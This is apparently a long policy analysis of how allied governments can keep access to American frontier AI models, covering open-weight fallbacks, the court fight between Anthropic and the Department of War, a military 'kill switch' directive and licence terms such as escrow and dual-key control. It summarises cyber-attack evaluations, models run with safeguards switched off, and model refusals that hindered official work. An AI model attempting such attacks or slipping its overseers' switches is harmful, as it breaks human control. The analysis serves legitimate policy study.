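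Better methods also halve the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, according to research that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. A government that waited two years could match today's best model with an eighth of the computing, but by then the leaders would be about 28 points ahead on Epoch AI's index at the usual rate of progress. Downloading an open-weight model of the same age would be cheaper for most governments.

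### How good is the open-weight fallback?

A joint evaluation of Kimi K3 is the best public evidence on how an open-weight fallback would perform in cyber defence. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published it on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot AI announced the model. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise two tests from the evaluation.

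The first, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for the best earlier open-weight model. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 achieved it on none of the 41 tasks, while the leading closed models achieved it on an average of 20.

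The second test was the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 got about 60 per cent as far as the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the best closed models did so six or seven times in ten. The gap in cyber skill is real, but ten attempts are too few to measure it precisely. A model that succeeds once in ten tries could have a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

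The gap may be smaller for defenders than these scores suggest. The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers cannot do that, as Hugging Face found during the July intrusion. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, which helps criminals as much as it helps security teams rehearsing an intrusion.

The best open-weight models are still Chinese. In October Mistral released Large 4, which has about a trillion weights, and promoted it as the strongest open-weight model built outside China. A European government that refuses to run a Chinese model would have to accept a weaker open-weight model, even by Mistral's account.

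Governments would also need to replace the stored copy regularly. When Kimi K3 appeared in July, it was about 5 points behind the best American model on Epoch AI's index. By November it was 16.7 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, or about 14 months of progress at the usual rate. The researcher Nathan Lambert estimated in June that open models trail the leaders by six to nine months, according to Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). A government would stay within that range only if it kept downloading and testing new releases.

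Storing a model costs far less than running it. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3 would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 linked AI chips. France paid €25 million in 2024 to expand a national supercomputer with 112 AMD chips. At the same price per chip, 64 would cost about €14 million. Newer chips may cost more, and a service for a whole government would need many of these 64-chip groups, but most European countries could afford one emergency copy for a cyber agency.

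### Could either producer close off the open-weight route?

China could stop its companies from publishing their next models. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest it might do so if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. A customer government would still have a working copy of its current model, but that copy would fall further behind every month unless another developer published a better one.

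Washington could also restrict Chinese models, and reports in July that it was considering this prompted two protests. The Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and companies, asked the administration to base safeguards on what a model can do and how people use it, not on whether its weights are public. Two days later, a group including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and IBM argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closed models, were arguing the opposite in Washington that week.

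An American ban would have little effect on a ministry that already had the weights on its own machines, but it could have a much greater effect on one that ran them through an American cloud company or planned to download them from an American website in an emergency. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own copies and enough computing capacity to run them. They also recommend regularly testing the switch from the hosted model to the stored one, because otherwise a ministry may discover during a crisis that its software does not work with the stored model.

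### GPS and Galileo

Satellite navigation is the best historical test of whether allies will pay to stop depending on a service that one friendly state can deny them. Until 1 May 2000, the United States deliberately added errors to the civilian GPS signal, which could make a receiver wrong by as much as 100 metres. When President Clinton announced the end of this practice, he also said that the United States had shown it could deny the signal in a particular region when its security was threatened.

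Europe went ahead with its own system, Galileo, after the degradation had stopped. The European Commission had proposed it in 1999, arguing that Europe should not depend on a foreign military system for services such as air traffic control, and that European industry should have a share of a growing market. In December 2001 the US deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, wrote to NATO defence ministers to object to the plan. French President Jacques Chirac warned the same month that without such projects Europe would become a vassal of the United States. EU transport ministers approved Galileo's development in March 2002.

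The Commission had expected Galileo to cost a little over €3 billion and to be working by 2008. Plans for private companies to pay much of the bill collapsed in 2007, and the EU took over the funding. The first services began in December 2016, eight years behind schedule. Between 2007 and 2020 the EU budgeted more than €10 billion for Galileo and a smaller system that improves the accuracy of GPS over Europe, though this included running costs as well as construction.

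In September 2007 the United States gave up part of its control over GPS by announcing that its next generation of satellites would not include the equipment for degrading the civilian signal worldwide. By then Europe had been developing Galileo for five years, and it continued. A supplier state that wants to prevent rivals from emerging probably has to offer a credible limit on its own control before its allies have committed money to an alternative.

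Britain's experience shows that a pooled project can create a new dependence. As an EU member, Britain helped pay for Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, but after it voted to leave, the EU refused to give it full access to the encrypted signal for governments and armed forces. In 2018 Britain began studying its own system, estimated to cost £3 billion to £5 billion, and abandoned the plan two years later. An ally that joins a European gigafactory or a partnership with Canada would want to know what happens to its access if it leaves or falls out with the other members.

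Woodward and Rogoyski consider GPS a close parallel to AI. The two cases are closely alike in why allies look for alternatives. Europe still worried about being denied GPS after the signal was no longer degraded, and 18 days without Fable 5 have had a similar effect.

The parallel with Galileo is a much weaker guide to what allies should build. Once Galileo worked, it gave users what GPS gave them, and its satellites last for more than a decade. A national AI model that equalled the best American one on the day of its release would be about 14 points behind a year later. To keep up, a government would have to keep paying for new, more expensive models. If training costs kept growing at their average rate since 2016, a factor of 2.4 a year, a new model would cost about 80 times as much after five years. Growth may slow as electricity and capital run short, but even at a much lower rate costs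 would keep rising, whereas a satellite system's costs fall once it is in orbit.

Governments that license foreign AI can fall back on a slightly outdated open-weight model, which can already handle most office work and some cyber defence. Europe had no such fallback in 2002, because it could not copy an older version of GPS and a navigation system with only a few satellites is of little use. For most governments, the affordable equivalent of Galileo is therefore a stored model, the machines to run it and staff who replace it every few months. They still want guarantees from Washington because this would not protect them from losing the best models.

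## Who may hold the switch over military systems

As a customer, the United States insists on a stronger guarantee than it has given any ally. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on AI for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Section 2(c) covers any AI system that American personnel depend on for their missions. It tells agencies to ensure that no "commercial entity or adversary" can prevent use of such a system, disable it, degrade it, or materially modify it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". A week later, the Commerce Department used export law to cut off every foreign user from Anthropic's two best models.

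The two acts do not strictly contradict each other. The memorandum protects systems used on missions, while the June order stopped commercial models that were three days old, too new for an allied army to depend on. But the order worked only because Anthropic had the kind of power over its foreign customers that the memorandum forbids a vendor to have over American forces.

A vendor that promised never to use its switch would still violate section 2(c), because the section covers what a vendor is able to do, whatever it intends. The wording leaves unclear whether the government's approval excuses all four acts or only modification. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* took the approval to cover disabling as well. If it covers only modification, a vendor could not keep a switch even to use at the Pentagon's request.

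Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. They can grant exceptions for up to a year, but must report each one to two presidential advisers. The memorandum also requires every system to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor the system and take corrective action. The government therefore wants its military AI to have a switch that the government itself holds.

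### The dispute behind the clause

The clause followed a quarrel with Anthropic over two limits on the use of Claude, which barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Department of War had long accepted both limits. While they were in place, it gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the undisputed facts in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

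That autumn the Department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (now titled Secretary of War) met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the Department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Together, these threats treated the company as both dangerous and indispensable. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered all federal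 agencies to stop using its products.

Emil Michael, the under-secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, wrote in a four-page memo that the Department feared Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of an operation, and that the model might "drift" as the company introduced new data. He also said Anthropic had demanded an approval role in operational decisions. He later explained that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic was offering to relax a rule, but the offer could easily sound like a veto to a commander, because the operation would have to wait until someone at the company answered.

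Anthropic responded to the fear of sabotage by stating under oath that it has no way to access a model it has handed over. A delivered model is also static, so it cannot drift. The government offered no evidence against this account. By the time of the California ruling, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

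*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses". Thayer also filed a brief supporting the government. The concern is valid even if Anthropic has no switch, because officers who are unsure whether a contract permits an operation may hesitate or plan without the model. But the Department could have solved that problem by choosing another supplier, which both sides agreed it was free to do.

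### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth made his designation under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. The law before the California court covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system or "otherwise subvert" it. The law before the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its use. The second law's wording is broader, which partly explains why the courts reached different outcomes.

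Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August. She found that the company did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk and that the government had punished the company for its public criticism. The government's conduct counted against it. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here". Agencies also kept discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

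The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Department on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion for the court relied mainly on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude before delivery, which had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the legal interpretation that decided the case: to "manipulate" a product meant only to arrange, operate or control it skilfully, and the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, had supported Anthropic in court.

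Both courts considered the same two incidents. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The D.C. Circuit took such refusals as evidence that built-in limits could interfere with official work. Judge Lin noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, not the government version, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The second incident involved Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Katsas described a dispute that left the Department uncertain whether the model would perform as needed. In Lin's account, an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software vendor, the company did nothing to stop the operation, and Amodei confirmed that it had no objection. The California court's account is more specific and makes the incident look minor.

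Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reports that she thought the law did not authorise the Department's action, and so did not reach the free-speech claim. CCIA quotes her as saying that Congress was aiming at "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She objected that, on the majority's reading, a contractor willing and able to enforce limits the Department finds unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reverses her position, summarising her as arguing that Anthropic did fall within the law's definition.

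Her objection matters beyond this case because every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If the Department can designate a developer over an openly disclosed refusal, it could designate almost any of them.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of late November, the September ruling stood.

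### Stopping a running model and refusing the next one

The California court found that Anthropic could not stop or change a model already in use. The D.C. Circuit was more concerned with what the company might build into a model before delivery. At the hearing in May, Katsas said it hardly mattered whether one looked at the current model or the one the Department would need in three months, which would be "totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A military customer replaces its model often, and each delivery gives the developer a new chance to add limits. The Department's own tests can miss a limit that only an unusual request would trigger.

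Neither ruling depended on whether a developer may refuse to deliver the next version at all. Anthropic wanted to keep supplying Claude under its two limits, and had repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another vendor. The majority's reading could still cover a refusal. The law mentions manipulating a product's "distribution" and "maintenance", and the majority took "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow. A future Secretary could argue that a vendor who withholds a new version controls its distribution to deny its use. The vendor could answer that nobody can manipulate a product the customer has never received.

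Section 2(c) does not cover such a refusal either, since it protects systems that personnel already depend on. The United States has other ways of getting the next model. The memorandum orders agencies to adopt models from several vendors faster, and Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act shows that officials will consider compulsion. By contrast, an allied ministry's best alternative suppliers are mostly under the same American law, and it cannot compel any of them.

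### If an ally copied the clause

If a European defence ministry adopted section 2(c), changing only "Federal Government" to its own name, the clause would rule out most of the ways American companies now sell their best models.

| What the ministry buys | Who could stop it | Allowed by the copied clause? |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Developer or cloud host | No |
| Sealed deployment with a lease that a company renews | That company | No |
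| Sealed deployment with keys in the ministry's custody | The ministry | Yes |
| Air-gapped deployment with a built-in expiry date | The developer, in advance | No, unless the ministry can remove the date |
| Air-gapped deployment with no expiry date | The ministry | Yes |
| Open weights on the ministry's own machines | The ministry | Yes |
| Any model on chips that need a vendor's licence to run | The chipmaker | No |

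Google's sealed Gemini, which shuts down after half an hour without contact, would fail, but the air-gapped system Google sold to NATO would pass if it works as Google describes. European vendors would get no special treatment, because a French company running a hosted model is also a commercial entity.

The copied clause would also have a large gap, because it forbids a switch held by a company or an adversary, and the US government is neither. If Washington held the keys to a sealed deployment, the sale would comply with the clause but leave the ally's ministry exposed to the party most likely to cut it off. The ally would need to add "or foreign government" to the clause.

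In the permitted sales, the supplier gives up all or nearly all control of the weights. A ministry that holds the keys to a sealed model can probably decrypt and copy it. A developer may accept that risk with its own government, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, but refuse it with a foreign one. The Commerce Department could also refuse an export licence. In practice, the copied clause might leave the ministry with open-weight models, older American models and whatever its own country can build.

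The AI Kill Switch Act could rule out even air-gapped sales if its requirement to keep a shutdown ability applied to copies on a customer's premises. American law would then require a switch that the ally's rule forbade, so no sale could comply with both. Congress would face the same conflict at home unless it exempted the Pentagon's own systems.

### Does the supplier state have a better claim?

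An American official could reply that the two clauses do different things. Section 2(c) removes a private company's hold over its own government, which voters can replace and courts can restrain, whereas the copied clause would remove a state's control over a dangerous export. States answer for proliferation in a way that vendors do not. Since 2004, for example, a UN Security Council resolution has required every state to control exports of materials that could help make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. If a model sold to an ally later helped someone build such a weapon, other governments would hold the United States responsible.

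This is a good reason to let the supplier state decide who receives a model, but a weaker reason to let it stop a model that an allied army is already using. The ally has the same duties under the UN resolution, and its troops need a reliable tool as much as American troops do. The supplier state can also act on proliferation without a switch, by vetting the ministry before the sale, forbidding it to pass the model on, inspecting its security and withholding the next version if it breaks the terms. The United States sells allies the F-35 on the understanding that it has no kill switch, and relies on their need for continued support.

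A remote switch on an ally's machines cannot disable a stolen copy of the model. The risk of theft does give the supplier an argument for control that it lacks with aircraft, because a thief can copy weights without the owner noticing, and an ally with poor security could lose a model to several hostile intelligence services at once. But encryption and guarded premises protect against theft, and the ministry can have both while holding its own keys.

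A harder objection is that the ally itself may abuse the system. Microsoft could suspend services to Israel's Unit 8200 because it hosted them. Under the copied clause, it could not have sold the services in that form, and neither Microsoft nor Washington could have stopped an ally from using a delivered copy against civilians. Refusing to supply the next version would put some pressure on such a government but would not end the abuse. Anyone who thinks allied governments are likely to misuse military AI should therefore reject the symmetry argument, and should also be uneasy about section 2(c), which gives American forces the same freedom from outside interruption.

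### A developer's switch or a government's

If somebody outside the customer government must hold a switch, the choice is between the developer and its home state. Hegseth argues that elected leaders should decide, not "unelected tech executives". That is persuasive when the customer is the US government, but Danes, for example, elected neither Trump nor Amodei. For an ally, legitimacy has to come from its own consent. An ally can set out a developer's powers in a contract and sue if the developer exceeds them, but it has little chance of getting an American court to overrule an American security decision. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the Pentagon's designation while the case went on. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military procurement during an active conflict. A court would probably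 also refuse a foreign ministry that asked it to restore access to a model in wartime.

The developer and the government also each lack information that the other has, so either may make mistakes if it decides alone. Anthropic knew how Claude failed, which is why it resisted the model's use in autonomous weapons, but it could not see what the Department was doing with the model. A government has intelligence about enemies and may know why an ally is acting as it is, but it can be badly wrong about the technology, as Michael's memo was about backdoors and drift.

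Commercial motives usually make a developer slow to cut off a paying customer, but they can also tempt it to charge more when the customer cannot leave. Neither tendency is dependable. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that the designation could cost it hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, yet it kept its two limits. A ministry should therefore not assume that a developer will keep its service running for the revenue. A government would lose less revenue from a cutoff than the developer would, so it has less reason to hesitate before ordering one.

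The courts disagreed about whether the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. Judge Lin concluded that officials wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising them. According to Reason's extract from the D.C. Circuit's opinion, the majority saw no link between the speech and the punishment, because Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding and the Department kept expanding its business with the company until talks over contract terms collapsed. That timeline is a fair point about motive, but the concern about government power remains because the penalties went far beyond ending a contract. Hegseth also announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. Within days, the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and other civilian agencies had cut off access to Claude.

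A developer's chief executive with strong views on a war could favour one side in it, but a developer controls only its own models, and a customer can turn to a competitor. Although the supplier state has the better claim to decide questions of war, a switch held by the state is more dangerous to an ally because the state can order all its companies to stop at once. Keeping the switch with the developer does not avoid this danger, because the state can order the developer to use it, as Commerce did in June.

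### A suspension during an allied operation

Imagine that three European countries are carrying out a five-day evacuation of their citizens from a port under attack. An American model screens 500 drone images an hour for gunmen and roadblocks. Without it, their analysts could screen 125 an hour. After 24 hours, researchers in the United States find a serious jailbreak, and the Commerce Department bars all foreigners from using the model. The order has nothing to do with the evacuation, and the officials who drafted it may not know the model is being used there.

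In this invented example, with 96 hours left, the effect depends on how the supplier delivered the model. Each hour without the model leaves 375 images unscreened.

| Arrangement | Hours without adequate screening | Images nobody screens |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted, no fallback | 96 | 36,000 |
| Hosted, with a tested fallback running after 6 hours | 6 | 2,250 |
| Sealed, 72-hour lease renewed daily, no fallback | 24 to 48 | 9,000 to 18,000 |
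| Air-gapped, no expiry date | 0 | 0 |

In the first case, neither the model nor anyone else processes 60 per cent of the operation's 60,000 images. The fallback removes most of this gap, though a weaker model would miss some threats that the American one would have caught. The sealed deployment gives the ministry at least two days to find a replacement or persuade Washington to renew the lease. Persuading Washington might take longer, since the first exemption in June 2026 came after two weeks and excluded allied governments.

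If American forces had joined the evacuation, section 2(c) should have ensured that no vendor could stop their copy. An American officer could then keep using the model after a Dutch officer in the same headquarters had lost access. The headquarters would have to decide whether the American could share the results, and American lawyers might need to decide whether sharing them counted as an export.

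If the enemy captured a vehicle carrying one of the machines, a sealed model would stop when its lease ran out, as the ministry would want. But the ministry could get the same protection by renewing the leases itself from a command centre at home. The supplier needs to hold the keys only if the ministry itself misuses the model, for instance by using the images to attack civilians. Evidence of that would probably take longer than five days to reach Washington or the developer. Microsoft took 50 days to act after a newspaper had published its findings. In a short operation, a supplier's switch would probably come too late to stop misuse, and it could easily interrupt an ally that had done nothing wrong.

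## Licence terms that limit the power to revoke

A supplier and a customer government can agree in advance on when the supplier may stop a model, how much warning it must give and what it owes if it stops the model wrongly. Such terms could let the supplier shut off the model in a real emergency while making it harder to do so in a trade dispute. Contracts for weapons and cloud services already contain several similar terms, but a company can keep few of these promises once its own government orders a cut-off.

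### Terms that already exist

The US government sells weapons to allies under a standard contract, the Letter of Offer and Acceptance, whose terms the Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA) publishes. A 2012 copy of DSCA's *Figure C5.F4. Letter of Offer and Acceptance (LOA) Standard Terms and Conditions* lets the US cancel or suspend a sale in "unusual and compelling circumstances" when the national interest requires it. The clause opens with the same words in the version on DSCA's site in July 2025. This wording is broad enough to cover a trade dispute, but the right to cancel or suspend ends at delivery.

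After that the buyer keeps the weapon, and Washington relies on conditions of use. The buyer may use it only for listed purposes, such as internal security and legitimate self-defence, and may not pass it on without consent. It must guard the weapon about as well as American forces would and let American officials inspect it.

These inspections, known as end-use monitoring, suit things that officials can count, and are difficult to carry out during a war. In January 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that inventories were overdue for about $1 billion of the $1.7 billion of closely monitored weapons sent to Ukraine, though the office did not examine whether anyone had diverted them. Officials would learn even less by counting copies of a model, because a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place. Inspectors would have to check which machines hold the decryption keys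 and whether anyone has altered the software on those machines. Even then, they would know where the licensed copy runs but not what the foreign government uses it for.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs a separate European cloud with staff in the EU. In the contract for that cloud, AWS (2025) promises 12 months' notice before it discontinues a region. If the law requires the closure, AWS only has to give as much notice as is "reasonably practicable". The clause covers the closure of a whole region, so withdrawing a single AI model would not trigger it. AWS must also challenge government demands for customer content that conflict with EU law, but the continuity clauses do not require it to challenge an order to stop the service.

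In April 2025 Microsoft promised to fight in court any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel (2026) reported in *One year on* that the promise was legally binding in contracts with European national governments and the European Commission. But Microsoft did not promise to disobey an order while contesting it, so a customer could lose months of service even if the challenge succeeded. An order that named one AI model might also fall outside a promise about "cloud operations".

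### What a company can promise

After the June order, Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, concluded in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that the government, not companies, would decide whether a model is too dangerous. An American developer therefore cannot lawfully promise to keep serving a foreign ministry after the Commerce Department forbids it. Obtaining an export licence in advance would not solve this, because the export regulations let Commerce suspend or revoke licences without notice.

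| Promise by an American company | Can it keep the promise after a US order to stop? |
|---|---|
| Never to suspend the model for commercial reasons | Yes, but this does not protect the customer from the order |
| To tell the customer at once | Usually, unless the order requires secrecy |
| To challenge the order in court | Yes |
| To refund fees or pay compensation | Usually, if the contract does not excuse it when a government intervenes |
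| To keep a hosted model running | No |
| To renew the key for a sealed model | Probably not |
| To leave a delivered copy alone | Yes |
| To deliver the next model | No |

The company's most reliable promise is about a copy it has already delivered, because it can keep that promise by doing nothing. For the company's other promises, the customer needs a commitment from the supplier state.

India has received the weakest kind of limit, a spoken assurance. S. Krishnan, the senior official at its technology ministry, said American officials had assured India in June that access to technology, "once it is provided, will not be cut off". He told Seth (2026), in *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*, that this was an understanding the Americans had "mentioned". The assurance makes a cut-off politically harder, but India could not enforce it in an American court. The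 EU asked for a guarantee and did not get even a spoken assurance. Reiners, who thinks Washington should give a guarantee, says it wants allies to be loyal to American technology while it keeps the right to exploit its dominance "when convenient".

A law passed by Congress would be firmer, because it could restrict what Commerce may order. Rozenshtein argues that if Washington intends to switch models on and off as national-security assets, Congress must set "meaningful standards and a defined process". He notes that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked for something similar days before the June letter. Amodei wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models based on outside assessments, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

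### Grounds, notice and exemptions

Woodward and Rogoyski propose that governments negotiate assurances like those used for energy and defence supplies: published criteria for restriction, advance consultation, exemptions for allies, and remedies. They do not specify how to draft these terms, so the details below are options.

A licence could publish a closed list of grounds for suspension, so that the supplier could suspend the model only if it named a ground on the list and gave the customer its evidence. The list might include theft of the weights, intruders in the customer's systems, use for a forbidden purpose, and a flaw that gives users a dangerous ability. If that last ground had covered only flaws that added materially to what other available models could do, Fable 5 would have kept running during the June dispute, provided Anthropic's evidence was correct.

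A closed list of grounds for revocation will miss dangers that nobody foresaw. The licence could therefore include a general emergency ground. A revocation on this ground would expire after, say, 14 days unless an independent reviewer confirmed it. A supplier state could still misuse the ground to pressure a customer, but only for two weeks, provided the licence barred the state from invoking it again on the same facts.

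Consultation would require the supplier state to explain its plan to the ally and hear the reply before acting, without giving the ally a veto. The notice period could depend on the reason for revocation. After a jailbreak, a few hours might be the longest safe notice, but even that would let a ministry save its work and switch to its fallback. For a change in policy, 90 days would be reasonable. A government that is deliberately misusing the model should get no notice, because it could use the time to complete the misuse.

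Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend an exemption for vetted allied defenders. An annex to the licence could name the exempt bodies, such as the national cyber agency, power-grid operators and incident-response teams. The exemption that Commerce improvised on 26 June for "certain trusted partners" (quoted in Mayer Brown, 2026) covered only American organisations.

A later promise to add allies would be worth little if Washington could remove them again. CEPA warned that access would become a privilege that the United States can grant or withdraw "at will", and that allies would scramble for a place on the list. The Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan concluded that allies would have to get used to being trusted partners "only in some cases". To protect allies from this, the annex would have to state that a body loses its exemption only through its own breach or a compromise of its systems.

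A guaranteed wind-down would keep the current model running at full speed and quality for a fixed period after notice, while a ministry moved its work elsewhere. If the move takes 60 days and the wind-down lasts 30, the ministry spends 30 days without an adequate replacement. It should therefore rehearse the move before negotiating the length of the wind-down. Woodward and Rogoyski advise customers to obtain notice and transition clauses "where these can be obtained", acknowledging that a small ministry may lack the bargaining power.

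The supplier state would have to honour the wind-down too. The US Treasury allows wind-down periods under some sanctions. After it sanctioned the Russian aluminium producer Rusal in April 2018, it let existing customers wind down their dealings and extended the deadline several times. The Commerce Department could write a similar period into an order about an AI model, at least when the danger does not require an immediate stop.

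### Stored weights

Escrow means leaving something with a neutral agent, who hands it over if an agreed event occurs. Software buyers have long used it to protect themselves in case a supplier goes bankrupt. With an AI model, the developer would deposit each new version in encrypted form, along with the software needed to run it. The customer would test that the deposit worked on its own machines. If the developer later suspended the model, a reviewer would decide whether the agreed grounds justified the suspension. If the reviewer decided they did not, the agent would give the customer the decryption key.

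Microsoft's European pledge is the closest existing arrangement. The company promised to store back-up copies of its code in Switzerland and to give European partners the legal right to use them if a court required it to suspend services. It has since set up a continuity partnership with Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP. Similarly, AWS's own European staff can use a replica of its source code if communications fail, according to ITPro's *What the new AWS European Sovereign Cloud means for enterprises*. Neither company's pledge mentions model weights. Microsoft's also depends on a court order, whereas the June suspension came by letter from a government department.

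US law could still apply to a model deposited abroad. A Swiss agent who gave an American model to a German ministry might be making a re-export, for which the US Commerce Department could require a licence. The agent would be harder to punish than an American company, but a bank or law firm acting as agent might refuse to take the risk if it had American business.

Escrow can also penalise a developer for its government's decision. Commerce ordered the suspension in June, but under an escrow clause Anthropic would have lost control of its most valuable asset. A developer might accept escrow for its own wrongful suspensions but not for those its government orders, which would make the clause useless in a case like June's.

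Even where the clause applies, a mistake by the reviewer is permanent, because the developer cannot recall weights once the customer has decrypted them. The escrow agent could reduce this risk by releasing a key that works only inside the customer's sealed hardware, which would let the customer run the model but make it much harder to copy. Escrow is still of little use to a government that lacks enough chips of its own to run the model.

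### Joint approval and the dual key

Under two-party approval, the supplier would need someone else's agreement before cutting off a customer. The obvious model is the "dual key" for American nuclear weapons stationed with allies. Britain's Royal Air Force operated 60 American Thor missiles between 1959 and 1963. The warheads stayed in American custody, and a launch required a British and an American officer to turn separate keys.

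Control was looser elsewhere in Europe. Members of Congress who toured NATO bases in late 1960 found American bombs already loaded on allied aircraft, with a single American sentry guarding them. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks that would keep American nuclear weapons in Europe from working without a code. Joint approval was already formally required, but the locks made it much more dependable because an ally holding a weapon could not use it alone.

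Under the nuclear rule, both governments must agree before anyone fires a weapon, so either can prevent its use. A licence that copied this rule directly would protect the supplier rather than the customer, because the supplier could stop the model by refusing to agree. A customer that wants reliable access needs the opposite rule, under which the model keeps running unless both parties agree to stop it. But then a government that was misusing the model could veto its own suspension.

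A neutral body holding a third key could break a deadlock between the supplier and the customer. The sealed model's lease would renew whenever any two of the three signed.

| Situation | Who signs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier refuses because of a trade dispute | Customer and neutral body | The model keeps running |
| Customer misuses the model | Customer only | The model stops when the lease expires |
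| Supplier state puts pressure on the neutral body | Customer only | The model stops when the lease expires |
| War cuts the customer's communications | Customer only | The model stops when the lease expires |

The neutral body decides the outcome whenever the other two disagree, so it should be outside the supplier state's jurisdiction, such as an agency of a third ally. To keep the model running in war, the neutral body would need staff and a signing device inside the customer's country, much as an American officer kept his key on site at a Thor base.

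A model also differs from a warhead in that it is useful only while it runs, whereas a nuclear weapon can deter an enemy without being fired. Officials may send the model thousands of requests an hour, so the key-holders can approve a period of use but not each request. Theft is also harder to detect. Guards can see that a warhead is missing, but a customer that copied the weights could run the model without the approval or knowledge of any of the three key-holders.

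### Independent review and compensation

Rasser proposes that Congress create an agency to review the security of frontier models, with its own emergency powers and protection against capture by industry or politicians. He argues that the present system is more exposed to capture than this agency would be, because in June one company's unverified claims about another company's product led to a worldwide shutdown. The agency would apply the same process to every developer and would not presume that Anthropic's account was right. He also wants a path to mutual recognition with allies, which might allow the United States to accept a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute.

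An individual licence could provide for review without waiting for Congress. The supplier and the customer might each appoint one member of a panel and choose a third together. The members would need security clearances, because a government will often rely on secret evidence. The licence would also need to specify whether the model keeps running during the review. If the model is suspected of having a dangerous flaw, it makes sense to stop it first and hold the review within, say, five days. If the dispute is over an alleged breach of contract, the model should keep running until the panel decides.

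Existing arrangements are less independent than this. The AWS European cloud has an advisory board of five EU citizens, but only two are unaffiliated with Amazon. Under standard American arms-sale terms, the two governments settle disagreements by consultation and agree not to take them to an outside tribunal. Washington would probably resist giving a foreign panelist a binding vote on a national-security order. A published advisory opinion is more realistic. It would make a pretext for revocation harder to maintain, although it would not restore access to the model.

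Compensation is the most familiar remedy, but ordinary refunds would be too small to matter. On a contract worth $10 million a year, a refund for 18 lost days comes to about $490,000, and an emergency move to another model could easily cost more. The parties could instead agree on a fixed daily payment based on the cost of running the fallback. Microsoft has accepted a comparable liability, promising to compensate customers if it discloses their data in violation of EU law.

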